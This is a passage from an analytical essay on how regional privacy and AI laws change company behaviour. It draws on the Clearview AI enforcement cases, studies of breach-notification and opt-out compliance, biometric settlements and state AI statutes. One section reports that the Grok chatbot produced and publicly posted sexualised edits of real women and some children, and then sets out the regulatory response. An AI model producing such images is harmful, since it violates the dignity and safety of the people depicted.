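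Companies have responded to regional privacy laws in different ways. When the EU's comprehensive privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide, while the *Los Angeles Times* blocked European readers. In 2022, Meta switched off some face filters in Illinois and Texas, both of which have biometric privacy laws.

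Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook announced that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America would have contracts with its American parent company instead of its Irish subsidiary. This is regulatory arbitrage, or arranging a business so that it falls under more lenient rules. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, call it "regulatory venue shopping" and see more consistent rules between countries as a way to prevent it. Google's charitable arm funded their report, and a large company has its own reasons to want consistent rules, but the argument holds regardless. Arbitrage works less well when a law applies according to where users are. Facebook could remove Brazilian users from the reach of European law by changing their contracts, but it couldn't do the same for German users, because the GDPR can cover people in the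 EU wherever the company is.

Companies can usually make different versions of software for different places more cheaply than different versions of cars, because they can look up a user's location and switch a feature off. An AI developer can likewise filter a chatbot's answers in one country at little cost, but training a second model for that country could cost as much as training the first. Rules about training are therefore more likely to spread beyond the places that adopt them than rules about outputs.

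### What the Constitution stops states from doing

American states have limited power to regulate outsiders. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have inferred that states may not burden that commerce too heavily on their own, a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts nearly always strike down a state law that favours local businesses over outside ones. Under the test from the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a law that treats both alike fails only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

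Companies long argued that a state law was also invalid if it effectively controlled business in other states. The Supreme Court rejected the broad form of that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), upholding California's ban on the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, but nearly all of that pork comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would have to rebuild their barns. The justices disagreed about whether and how judges should weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objection to cruelty.

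A state can therefore probably set conditions for software sold to its own residents, even if the developer changes the product everywhere. Its authority is weaker when it tries to govern dealings between outsiders. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down part of a California law that required sellers to pay artists a royalty on art resold outside the state.

The *Pike* test makes judges consider costs that legislators have reason to ignore, but it corrects only part of the problem in the spillover model. For the state that gets a fifth of the benefits and bears a tenth of the costs, residents gain 20 at x = 1, the best rule for everyone, while outsiders bear costs of 45. A judge who compared only those two numbers might strike the rule down, because the test leaves out the 80 that outsiders gain. The dormant Commerce Clause also does not help when a state regulates too little, since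 no one can use it to make a state pass a law.

Congress can lift the limit, as it did for car emissions when it let California set its own standards with federal permission and let other states adopt them.

### Clearview AI and the European regulators

Clearview AI, a company in New York, copies photographs of people from public websites and social media. Its software turns each face into numbers that describe its geometry. A police officer who uploads a photo of a stranger gets other photos of the same person, with links to the sites they came from. The American judge Hamilton (2026) explained in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* that a search can reveal someone's name, friends, politics and religion. The company says it has collected more than 60 billion photos, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group.

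The *New York Times* exposed the business in January 2020, and European regulators found that it had broken the GDPR. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it was complying. In 2024 the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million and issued four orders that effectively required it to stop operating in the EU, according to the Library of Congress's *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). A British fine brought the total to about €100 million, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*.

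Max Schrems, who leads noyb, says Clearview has not paid (The Star, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025). Clearview did not formally object to the Dutch fine and so lost its right to appeal. The Dutch regulator admitted that it didn't expect to be paid, which a spokesman called "unacceptable" (DutchNews.nl, 2024).

Clearview had almost nothing to lose in Europe. The GDPR requires many foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU, but *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, a notice from the board of European privacy regulators (EDPB), lists Clearview's failure to do so among its violations. In 2021 the company said it had never had a contract with an EU customer (Meyer, 2021). American courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments, and the statute most states use to enforce foreign money judgments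 excludes fines and other penalties.

A rule clearly covered the harm, but the chance of enforcing it was close to zero, so under the earlier formula a larger fine could not help. Fragmentation within Europe was not the main obstacle, because the EU countries were all applying the same comprehensive law. A single EU regulator would still have had to enforce that law against a company overseas.

European authorities had more success with Clearview's possible customers. Meyer noted that Sweden's privacy regulator had ruled that Swedish police officers broke the law by using the app. Such rulings can keep Clearview from selling to European police forces, but they don't remove anyone's photo from the database.

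Fines sometimes go unpaid even when a company is within a regulator's reach. Ireland's privacy regulator supervises Google, Meta and TikTok for much of the EU because their European headquarters are in Dublin. It has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) explains that a court must confirm each fine before the company has to pay. Those companies have offices and revenue in Europe, so they will probably have to pay whatever survives their appeals, but a fine paid years later deters less than a prompt one.

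### The British ruling on jurisdiction

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In May 2022 its privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting British residents' images and delete those it had. Clearview appealed, and in 2023 a tribunal ruled that the ICO had no power over the company's processing because Clearview's clients were foreign police forces and security agencies.

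A higher tribunal reversed that in October 2025. The law covers a foreign company if its processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*, Williams, Church and Butler (2025) held that automatically collecting and sorting data for later profiling can count as monitoring, even if no person is watching. They also held that the law covers a company if its processing is related to monitoring done by its customers, and that selling to foreign governments does not exempt a private company. They sent the case back to the first tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law. In *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the ICO welcomed the ruling as proof that the law applies to such companies wherever they are.

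Clearview went to the Court of Appeal, where a three-day hearing began on 19 October 2026. The court must decide whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its processing is related to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states exempts it. Privacy International, a privacy charity that supports the regulator, says Clearview loses outright if the court finds that the company itself monitors behaviour, according to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*.

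If the ICO wins, it will have established that British law covers Clearview, which should also help it against foreign companies that have British offices or customers. But it will still need a way to collect any fine from Clearview. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview has argued an order to delete data could end its business. A company in that position has a strong reason to stay out of Britain and keep the data.

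In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which makes some privacy violations a crime. PPC Land reported that the complaint also targets individual executives. A conviction could matter to an executive who wants to travel to Europe, even if the company has no money there. Prosecutors would first have to take up the case.

### What the Illinois law achieved

Clearview could not ignore American courts. In May 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several community groups sued under the Illinois biometric law, which legislators had written after a fingerprint-payment company went bankrupt. Clearview argued that the law did not regulate conduct outside Illinois, according to *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*, an entry in DAIL's database of AI lawsuits. A judge let the case proceed, and the parties settled in May 2022.

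ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* reports that the settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals access to its database anywhere in the United States. For five years, Clearview also may not serve any government body in Illinois, including the police. It must let Illinois residents block their faces from search results and keep trying to filter out photos taken in the state. It also had to stop giving free trials to individual police officers without their employers' approval.

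One state's law thus led to a nationwide restriction, but a narrower one than the ACLU's "big win" suggests. Clearview had already told a court in 2020 that it was ending its private customers' accounts, so the settlement mainly made that permanent. The company can still collect faces and sell searches to police in other states, and the ban on serving Illinois agencies ends in 2027. A judge might have been unable to impose the nationwide terms after a trial, but Clearview agreed to them because losing could have been ruinous. At $1,000 for each negligent violation, damages for a million Illinois faces would come to $1 billion, and the company's estimated value in January 2024 was $225 million.

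In a separate nationwide class action, the compensation proposed for each victim depended on where they lived. Clearview could not pay a large judgment, so the two sides agreed in principle in 2023 to give victims the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $52 million. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of that fund. Residents of California, New York and Virginia, which had less specific laws, would get five, and everyone else would get one. Hamilton explained that people in the last group had only a "speculative" claim that Clearview had unfairly enriched itself. He added that the rules on such claims differ so much between states that a nationwide order would be nearly impossible to write.

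The deal did not restrict Clearview's business, and victims would have gained from the company's growth. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reported that a bipartisan group of states wanted the company to at least offer everyone in the class an opt-out. In July 2026 Hamilton's court threw out the settlement on the separate ground that nobody had represented the people who would get only one share when the lawyers divided the money. The court accepted that differences in state law might justify unequal shares.

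When a new state privacy law requires an opt-out, Clearview either offers one to that state's residents or stops doing business there, according to Hamilton. This has protected residents of California and Virginia, but not those of New York, the company's home state, which had no such law. A single federal law with the Illinois rules would have given all Americans the same claim, but it would not have helped Europeans.

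### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to edit photos of real women to show them in bikinis or underwear, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures were of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

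Unlike Clearview, X had users in nearly every country that objected, and it earned advertising and subscription money in many of them; authorities acted within weeks.

| Authority | First major steps in 2026 | Power it used | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's IT ministry | 2 January | Threat to remove X's legal immunity for users' posts | X removed thousands of posts and hundreds of accounts |
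| Indonesia | 10 January | Power to block online services | Grok blocked until 1 February, when X had promised safeguards |
| Malaysia | 11 January | Communications law | Grok blocked until 23 January |
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | 12 January | Online Safety Act, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue | Formal investigation |
| California's attorney general | 14 January | State laws, including one on sexual deepfakes | Investigation, then a demand to stop two days later |
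| European Commission | 8 and 26 January | Digital Services Act, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue | Order to keep documents, then a formal investigation |

On 9 January, X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it said Grok would no longer let any user edit photos to put real people in revealing clothing. It also said it would block users from generating images of real people in such clothing where that was illegal. The editing ban therefore applied worldwide, while the generation ban depended on each country's law. Reporters still obtained such images afterwards, including from the separate Grok app.

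None of these authorities had to collect a fine to get a response. Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access, which any country that controls its networks can do if it is willing. Blocking would have been useless against Clearview, whose customers and database were mostly in the United States. The number of authorities probably also helped. X could have given up the Malaysian market, but not Malaysia, Britain, India and the EU at once. It's impossible to say which authority mattered most, because they acted within days of each other as public outcry grew.

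The cases differed in three ways besides users and revenue. Grok's images appeared in public, while people couldn't see Clearview adding their faces to a private database. Many countries already had laws against sexual deepfakes, so nobody there had to argue that the law covered them. And xAI could remove a feature and keep its business, whereas Clearview's whole business was the practice that regulators wanted to stop. The Grok case is therefore good evidence that many countries can respond quickly to a visible and familiar harm, but weaker evidence that they can do so when the harm is hidden or unfamiliar.

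An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, took effect in December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the Commission was by then also asking Google, Apple and Meta how such apps reached users through their platforms. Pressure on app stores may work even when a developer has no office in Europe, because the companies that run the stores have offices there.

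### Whether liability can follow an AI supply chain

Clearview and X each controlled their own product, but with many AI systems, different companies in different countries collect the data, train the model, adapt it and sell it. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that liability law confined to one territory can't deal adequately with such supply chains. Courts award compensation country by country, while a fault in one widely used model can spread to products in many countries at once. Tran contrasts these supply chains with cloud computing, where the customer usually has a contract with an identifiable provider.

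Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a freely downloadable American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, local law can probably hold the company responsible, but it is unsettled whether the American developer owes anything. Another example is an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. His case raised questions about which country's courts and laws applied, but no court answered them because he did not pursue it.

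The running example shows how borders could weaken the developer's incentives. A $4 million precaution prevents $8 million of expected harm. If that harm falls evenly across ten countries, each country's victims bear $800,000 of it. If courts in only three countries can make the developer pay, and each charges only for harm to local victims, the precaution saves the developer $2.4 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer skips it. Courts in at least six countries would have to make the developer pay before the precaution saved it more than $4 million.

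Tran's argument is convincing about incentives but less so about how often territorial law fails. The examples are mostly hypothetical, and Tran does not count cases in which victims went uncompensated because of a border. Tran also combines problems that borders cause with one that would exist without them. Victims often can't tell why an AI system failed or which company's work was at fault, but that would be true even if every company were in the same city. Borders add only the difficulty of choosing a court, choosing a law and collecting compensation from someone abroad.

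Territorial law can also affect what a foreign manufacturer does by making someone local liable for its defective products, even if a court can't reach the manufacturer itself. The EU's revised product liability law, which covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, lets injured people claim from an importer or authorised representative if the manufacturer is outside the EU. This gives importers a reason to ask about the manufacturer's testing, or to demand a contract under which the manufacturer covers their losses.

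This works poorly for models that anyone can download. The developer may have no importer, no contract with the people who build on its model, and no revenue in the country where someone gets hurt. The medical chatbot company would then bear the liability alone, though it did not train the model and may know little about how it fails. If the company is a small start-up, it may be unable to pay. Tran looks to shared compensation funds and other international schemes for such cases, but does not propose a specific design and doubts that rival governments would agree on one.

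## What the privacy laws changed in company behaviour

There is a record of how companies responded to privacy laws, as well as of the incentives those laws created. States passed similar laws in different years, so researchers can compare states that had a law with those that did not yet have one. They can also test compliance by visiting websites and writing to data brokers.

### Breach notification and identity theft

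Breach notification laws spread from California to all fifty states between 2003 and 2018, which lets researchers compare states that had passed one with states that had not. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared changes in the number of identity thefts that victims in each state reported to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends. The laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average (5.7% in a draft of the paper).

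It made sense to count thefts instead of breaches. A notification law makes companies report breaches they would otherwise have kept quiet, so recorded breaches can rise even while security improves. But theft reports are flawed too, because many victims never complain, and in one survey 56% did not know how the thief had got their information. The estimate also doesn't isolate deterrence. Companies may protect data better because they fear bad publicity, but thefts may fall partly because people who learn of a breach freeze their credit.

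Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, repeated the analysis with about twenty years of identity theft reports. Kesari compared each state that passed a law with a weighted average of states without one, choosing the weights so that the two identity theft rates matched before the law. A state's first law lowered reports by about 5.6%, close to the earlier result. Kesari also estimated the effects of particular provisions, many of which states added later.

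| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| First breach notification law | −5.6% |
| Company must also notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Company must also notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for notifying people | −9.3% |
| Law also covers encrypted data | About −10% |
| Victims can sue | −3.4% |
| No exception for breaches that pose little risk | About +5% |

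Telling a regulator seems to help more than telling only the victims, who may not know what to do with the news. Giving victims the right to sue had a small effect, and reports rose in three of the states after they created that right. Kesari attributes this to the trouble victims have proving their losses and their standing to sue. These estimates are less certain than they look, because states that add strict provisions may differ from other states in ways the stand-ins miss. A national company may also improve its security everywhere when one state acts, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it was.

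A third re-estimate, *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023), was more pessimistic, finding no fall in the number of breaches or records exposed. It did find less identity theft between 2005 and 2010, but the effect disappeared when the period was extended to 2019. Vaaler and Greenwood suggest that inconsistent state standards and poor public information may explain the results. However, extra reporting could hide a real improvement in their count of breaches, a problem Romanosky and colleagues had tried to avoid. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* used a similar comparison and found significantly fewer breaches at firms after the laws passed, so the question remains open.

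*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) measured a security decision directly, by recording which version of web server software 213,810 companies were running. Old versions have known holes that hackers can use. After California passed its breach disclosure law, companies based there ran software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been, a difference of perhaps ten days. The thousand most popular sites moved to software about a month newer. These changes were modest, even allowing for the fact that the law covered any company with Californian customers, which gave some of the out-of-state companies in the comparison reason to update too.

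Companies may have little to fear from publicity about a data breach. In September 2014 a journalist revealed that hackers had stolen card details from the hardware chain Home Depot, which later put the number of cards at 56 million. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, reasoned that angry customers could leave only if they had somewhere else to shop. They compared 188 stores within three miles of a branch of the rival chain Lowe's with 114 that were farther away, and found no sign that the first group lost sales over the next ten weeks or so. Their sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 15%, but their count of customer visits is more precise and makes a fall in visits of more than about 5% unlikely.

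### Whether websites honour the opt-out signal

California requires companies covered by its privacy law to obey Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that lets people refuse data sales on every site at once. For the signal to work, a website has to record it and pass it to the advertisers whose code runs on the page, and the advertisers then have to change what they do.

Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, sent the opt-out signal to 11,708 sites and checked whether it appeared in the short text records where sites note a visitor's choice. Among the sites that sold or shared data and kept such records, 44% registered the opt-out in all of them in December 2023 and 45% in April 2024. An August 2022 study had found 12%, but it used a different method to decide which sites the law covered. About two-thirds of the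 sites that sold or shared data kept no such records, so the audit could not measure how they treated the signal.

Far fewer advertisers seem to receive the visitor's choice. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, visited 7,896 popular sites from Californian internet addresses in late 2025 and found that 82.7% of advertisers never received the choice in either of the industry's two standard formats. Browsers also send the signal directly to advertisers, so an advertiser could still know about the choice. Yet opting out by any method they tried only slightly reduced the advertising material and tracking images that loaded.

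Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal (2026), in *PrivAudit*, found a larger effect on cookies, the small files that let a company recognise a browser. On sites subject to California's law, the signal cut tracking cookies by 55%, and those from outside companies by 41%. Both findings can be right, because a site can keep loading an advertiser's code but stop it from storing a cookie. But of the sites that claimed in their privacy policies to honour the signal, 39% showed no reduction.

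Some of the trackers belong to companies with many lawyers and engineers. CalMatters (2026) reported on an audit of more than 7,000 sites by webXray, a firm led by a former Google privacy engineer. The audit found that Google kept tracking in 86% of cases despite the signal, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%. Microsoft replied that it needs certain cookies to run its services, and Google said the audit misunderstood its products. Their objections have some merit, because a cookie does not prove that anyone sold or shared data, and California lets companies pass data to contractors that may not use it for their own purposes. The audits therefore do not measure the rate of lawbreaking, but they are hard to reconcile with widespread compliance.

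The penalties help explain the results. Dawoud and colleagues recount that the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in a case that was partly about ignoring the signal, and that the health website Healthline paid $1.55 million after its sites kept sharing data about readers who had opted out. California's attorney general brings such cases one company at a time. The state's privacy agency has also fined companies, but a site that ignores the signal can expect to go a long time without a penalty.

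### Data brokers and the single deletion system

California requires data brokers to register with the state. PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks* put the number of registered brokers at more than 540 in December 2025, and the law firm Paul, Weiss later counted more than 600. Nobody has a reliable count of the brokers that should have registered. A broker that doesn't register risks a fine of $200 a day, or $73,000 for a full year, but pays it only if the state finds out that the broker exists.

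Registered brokers often fail to answer requests from people whose data they sell. In late 2024, Van Kempen and colleagues sent access requests to 454 registered brokers, and more than 40% never replied. Some that did reply asked for personal details they did not already hold, to verify the requester's identity. *Let My Data Go* (2026) tested opt-out requests on 358 brokers and deletion requests on 322, and reported even lower response rates. That study used invented identities, which limited the information the researchers could give brokers. Many brokers may also have treated a web form's confirmation page as their reply, so silence did not always mean they had ignored the request.

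Other brokers make the rights hard to use. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) examined the request procedures of 250 brokers and found that over 43% did not let people exercise all of their rights. Most brokers had received fewer than 60,000 requests in total, while a few had received more than 20 million. Brokers that followed the rules granted most of the requests they got.

Before 2026, a Californian who wanted to leave every data broker's database had to find and complete hundreds of separate procedures. At ten minutes each, 600 requests would take 100 hours. In January 2026 the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, opened a website called DROP that sends one deletion request to all registered brokers. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), the system scrambles each person's details into codes. Since 1 August, brokers have had to download the codes,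 compare them with their own records, and delete any matches within 45 days.

More than 300,000 people had signed up by June, according to CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026), and Paul, Weiss later put the number at over 475,000. That is only a little over 1% of Californians. Clym, a company that sells privacy-compliance software, reports that about 30% of registered brokers had begun processing requests in the first week of August. The other 70% may still have been complying with the law, because brokers have to collect new requests only once every 45 days. The number of records brokers deleted would be a better measure. The law firm Manatt, in *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*, says CalPrivacy planned to review results from the first 90 days.

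DROP changes both the paperwork and the expected penalty. A broker that fails to carry out deletion requests risks a fine of $200 per request per day. A broker that held data on 10,000 of the people who had signed up and ignored their requests for 30 days could be fined $60 million. The agency can see in its own system whether a broker has collected the requests, so it no longer has to wait for individuals to complain. It still needs audits to check that brokers deleted the data they reported deleting, and regular audits do not start until 2028.

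### The large recoveries in Illinois and Texas

A few cases led to much larger payments. From about 2011, Facebook scanned the photos people uploaded, built a numerical template of each user's face, and suggested names for the people in new pictures. Users in Illinois sued in 2015 under the state's biometric law. Facebook offered $550 million to settle in January 2020. The judge doubted that this was enough, and the company raised its offer to $650 million.

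Only the attorney general can enforce Texas's biometric law, and no attorney general brought a case under it until February 2022, when the state sued Meta over the same face templates. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years. Google settled with Texas in May 2025 for $1.375 billion, which Tech Brew rounds to $1.4 billion. The Google settlement covered claims about location tracking, private browsing, and face and voice data.

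| | Facebook, Illinois | Meta, Texas | Google, Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $650 million | $1.4 billion | $1.375 billion |
| Worldwide revenue in the year before the settlement | $70.7 billion | $134.9 billion | $350 billion |
| Sum in days of that revenue | 3.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Length of the conduct | About 9 years | About 10 years | At least 7 years for face and voice data, according to Texas |
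| Did the practice stop nationwide? | Yes, in late 2021 | It had stopped before Texas sued | Only partly |

Few companies would dismiss a settlement this large relative to their revenue in the state concerned, even though it equalled only a few days of Facebook's worldwide revenue and covered a decade of conduct. Facebook took in about $30 billion in the United States in 2019. If users in Illinois were worth as much to it as other Americans, they brought in a little under $1.2 billion, so the settlement cost Facebook more than half a year's revenue from the people it covered.

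The effect on Facebook's use of face recognition is harder to judge. The Illinois settlement required the company to turn face recognition off by default and to delete the templates of the Illinois users it covered unless they agreed to let the company keep them. In November 2021 Meta announced that it would shut the system down everywhere and delete more than a billion templates, citing public concern and unclear rules. A 2019 federal order also restricted the company's use of face recognition, so the shutdown can't be attributed to Illinois alone. Little of it can be attributed to Texas, which sued three months after the announcement. Meta has since brought face recognition back for narrower purposes, such as detecting advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces.

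Google said that its settlement concerned policies it had changed long before and would not require further changes to its products. Its photo service still groups pictures by face. For people outside Texas, the main benefit is that the size of the payment may make other companies more cautious.

### How the right to sue changed the expected penalty

The right to sue had little effect in breach cases but a large effect in Illinois, because the state's biometric law sets damages in advance. A person whose face Facebook scanned could claim $1,000 or $5,000, depending on how culpable the company was, even though they had lost no money. In 2019 the state's supreme court confirmed that people can sue over a violation without showing any further injury.

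Fixed damages also make harms that would otherwise be too small worth a lawyer's time. About 6.9 million people were eligible for the Facebook settlement. Damages of $1,000 each would have totalled $6.9 billion, and damages of $5,000 each almost $35 billion. The company paid about $94 per eligible person, or 9% of the lower figure. The lawyers' share was still worth tens of millions of dollars, which gave them reason to spend years on the case.

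Suppose a practice earns a company $5 million and affects a million residents of one state. If only the state can sue, with a 5% chance that it does and a settlement of $1.5 million, the expected penalty is $75,000, so the company continues the practice. If residents can sue for $1,000 each, $1 billion is at stake. With a 20% chance of a successful suit and a settlement of 9% of that amount, the expected penalty is $18 million, so the company does better to ask for consent or drop the practice.

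Some companies withheld products that used facial recognition, but only in certain states. Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo, which can recognise faces, in Illinois. In 2018 Google left Illinois and Texas out of a feature that matched people's selfies with paintings. These decisions are better evidence of deterrence than the settlements, because the companies acted before anyone sued over those products. They also left people in Illinois without products that some of them would have wanted.

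Damages can be too high as well as too low. Many Illinois suits have been against ordinary employers whose staff clock in with a fingerprint. In a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that each scan was a separate violation. The company said it could owe as many as 9,500 workers more than $17 billion, a sum unrelated to any harm they suffered.

In August 2024 the legislature amended the law so that a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method owes damages only once. White Castle's maximum for its 9,500 workers would be between $9.5 million and $47.5 million. Judges at first disagreed about whether the amendment applied to cases already under way. The amendment changes much less for a company in Facebook's position, since 6.9 million people could still claim $1,000 each. It therefore removed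 the most extreme penalties but kept the incentive to comply for a company that collects data from millions of people.

Large penalties can come from a state attorney general as well as from private lawsuits. Texas law allows up to $25,000 per violation, and the state's attorney general recovered more than twice as much from Meta as the Illinois users did. Texas also recovered far more from Google than the $391.5 million that a group of 40 states got in a 2022 settlement over location tracking, although the Texas deal covered more claims. But private lawyers in Illinois sued Meta seven years before Texas did, and by the time Texas sued, they had shown that such a case could succeed.

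Fixed damages may also matter for newer technology. Nicholas Farnsworth, a lawyer at Orrick, told Andrews that class actions over AI can be "fairly creative", particularly under statutes that set damages in advance. Few courts have decided how the older laws apply to AI, so a company cannot be confident that its practice falls outside them.

### What people in other states gained

Californian law has changed what people in other states see online. For *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (2024), Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues checked 1,016 websites twice a month from January to July 2023, connecting from California, Virginia, Colorado, Utah and Illinois, the last of which had no comprehensive privacy law. Of the 581 sites that showed an opt-out link in at least one of these states, 453 showed it in all five and only nine showed it just in California.

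However, a site that shows an opt-out link may not grant the request. When Tran and colleagues opened Walmart's link from Illinois and chose that state as their residence, the site showed a notice that the request was not available there. They did not test how often sites refuse such requests, so the share that let people in Illinois opt out could be well below 78%. A company can save money by using one page design for the whole country and still refuse the requests it has no duty to grant.

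The law also affected companies it does not cover. Dawoud and colleagues found that 43% of the websites outside its scope mention it in their privacy policies. These sites may be copying a template or preparing for when they grow large enough to be covered. Kesari suspects that breach laws have similar effects, because notice to one state's regulator can alert people in other states, and a company that encrypts its data for one state may do so for all.

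The laws bring the greatest gains when a company changes a single system for everyone, as Meta did when it deleted its face templates. The gains are smallest when a company can limit them to residents of one state. Only Californians can use DROP, for example, and only people in Illinois received the money from Facebook.

### Which failures a single law would share

Most of the opt-out failures came from weak enforcement, not fragmentation. The researchers connected from California, where a clear rule already required companies to honour the signal, but many sites ignored it. If Congress copied California's law for the whole country but gave enforcers no more resources per company, compliance would be unlikely to improve. Europe has had much the same trouble with stricter rules. Aziz and Wilson cite studies in which between 40% and 92% of websites set tracking cookies before European visitors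 had agreed to them. The unanswered letters to data brokers also reflect a failure of enforcement within one state.

Weak duties also explain part of the record. A breach law requires a company to report a leak but not to prevent it, and all fifty states now have one, so a federal version would add little. Vaaler and Greenwood suggest that inconsistent standards made these laws ineffective, which is possible, but they had no national law to compare them with. Opt-out rights are also weak against hard-to-foresee harms because they protect only people who object before anything has gone wrong. A consent rule like the one in Illinois does not depend on users guessing how a company might later misuse a scan of their face.

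Fragmentation did cause some of the failures. The refusal Walmart gave people in Illinois would make no sense under a national law. Banks are another example. A federal statute covers their customers' financial data, while state law may cover other data about visitors to their websites. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) found 1,252 banks whose sites set marketing cookies, but only 64 bank sites that respected the opt-out signal. Some of those banks may be too small for California's law to apply. Aziz and Wilson also found sites whose records of a visitor's choice contradicted each other. The newer format has separate sections for different states and countries, which allows such conflicts. The advertising industry's move from one format to another also caused some of them.

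Fragmentation had its largest effect on the size of penalties. Illinois has about one in 26 Americans, so if everyone in the country had had the same right to sue as Illinois residents and had recovered as much per person, Facebook would have paid about $17 billion, almost a quarter of its 2019 revenue. Scaling up the Texas settlement with Meta in the same way gives about $15 billion. But a national law would lead to payments this large only if it kept penalties as strong as those in Illinois or Texas, and the SECURE Data Act would give individuals no right to sue.

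## AI laws in the American states and the 2026 agent incidents

State AI laws are much newer than privacy laws. The main ones took effect in 2026 or will take effect in January 2027, except for a New York City law on hiring software, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. Whether a privacy law applies depends mostly on who holds the data or where the people it describes live. Some AI laws apply based on the decision the software influences and others based on how much computing went into the model, while the Texas law depends largely on what the company intended.

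### What brings a company under each law

| Law | Trigger | Whom it binds | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring law (enforced since July 2023) | Software that largely drives a hiring or promotion decision | Employers and employment agencies | Yearly bias audit, public summary, notice to candidates | $1,500 per violation; each day of use counts separately |
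| Colorado's 2024 act (never enforced) | AI that is a "substantial factor" in a major decision, such as one on a job or a loan | Developers and the businesses that use their systems | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination; impact assessments | $20,000 per violation |
| Colorado's replacement (from January 2027) | Software that "materially influences" such a decision | Developers and the businesses that use their systems | Notices, documentation and rights for consumers | Only the attorney general can seek penalties |
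| Texas's act (since January 2026) | Intent to cause one of several listed harms | Anyone who develops or uses AI in Texas | Not building or using AI for those ends | $200,000 per violation that the company can't fix |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | AI developers, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework; reports on models and serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
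| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | AI developers, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Colorado's 2024 act went furthest towards making companies look for harm in advance. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it covered decisions about education, employment, finance, health care, housing and insurance, among others. Companies would have had to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable discrimination, and those using AI systems would have had to assess the systems' effects.

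The act never came into force. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, and after a federal lawsuit the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. The governor signed a lighter replacement on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator behind both laws, conceded that the first had been "pretty aggressive" (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)). A pending legal challenge by xAI, Grok's developer, might delay the replacement too (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

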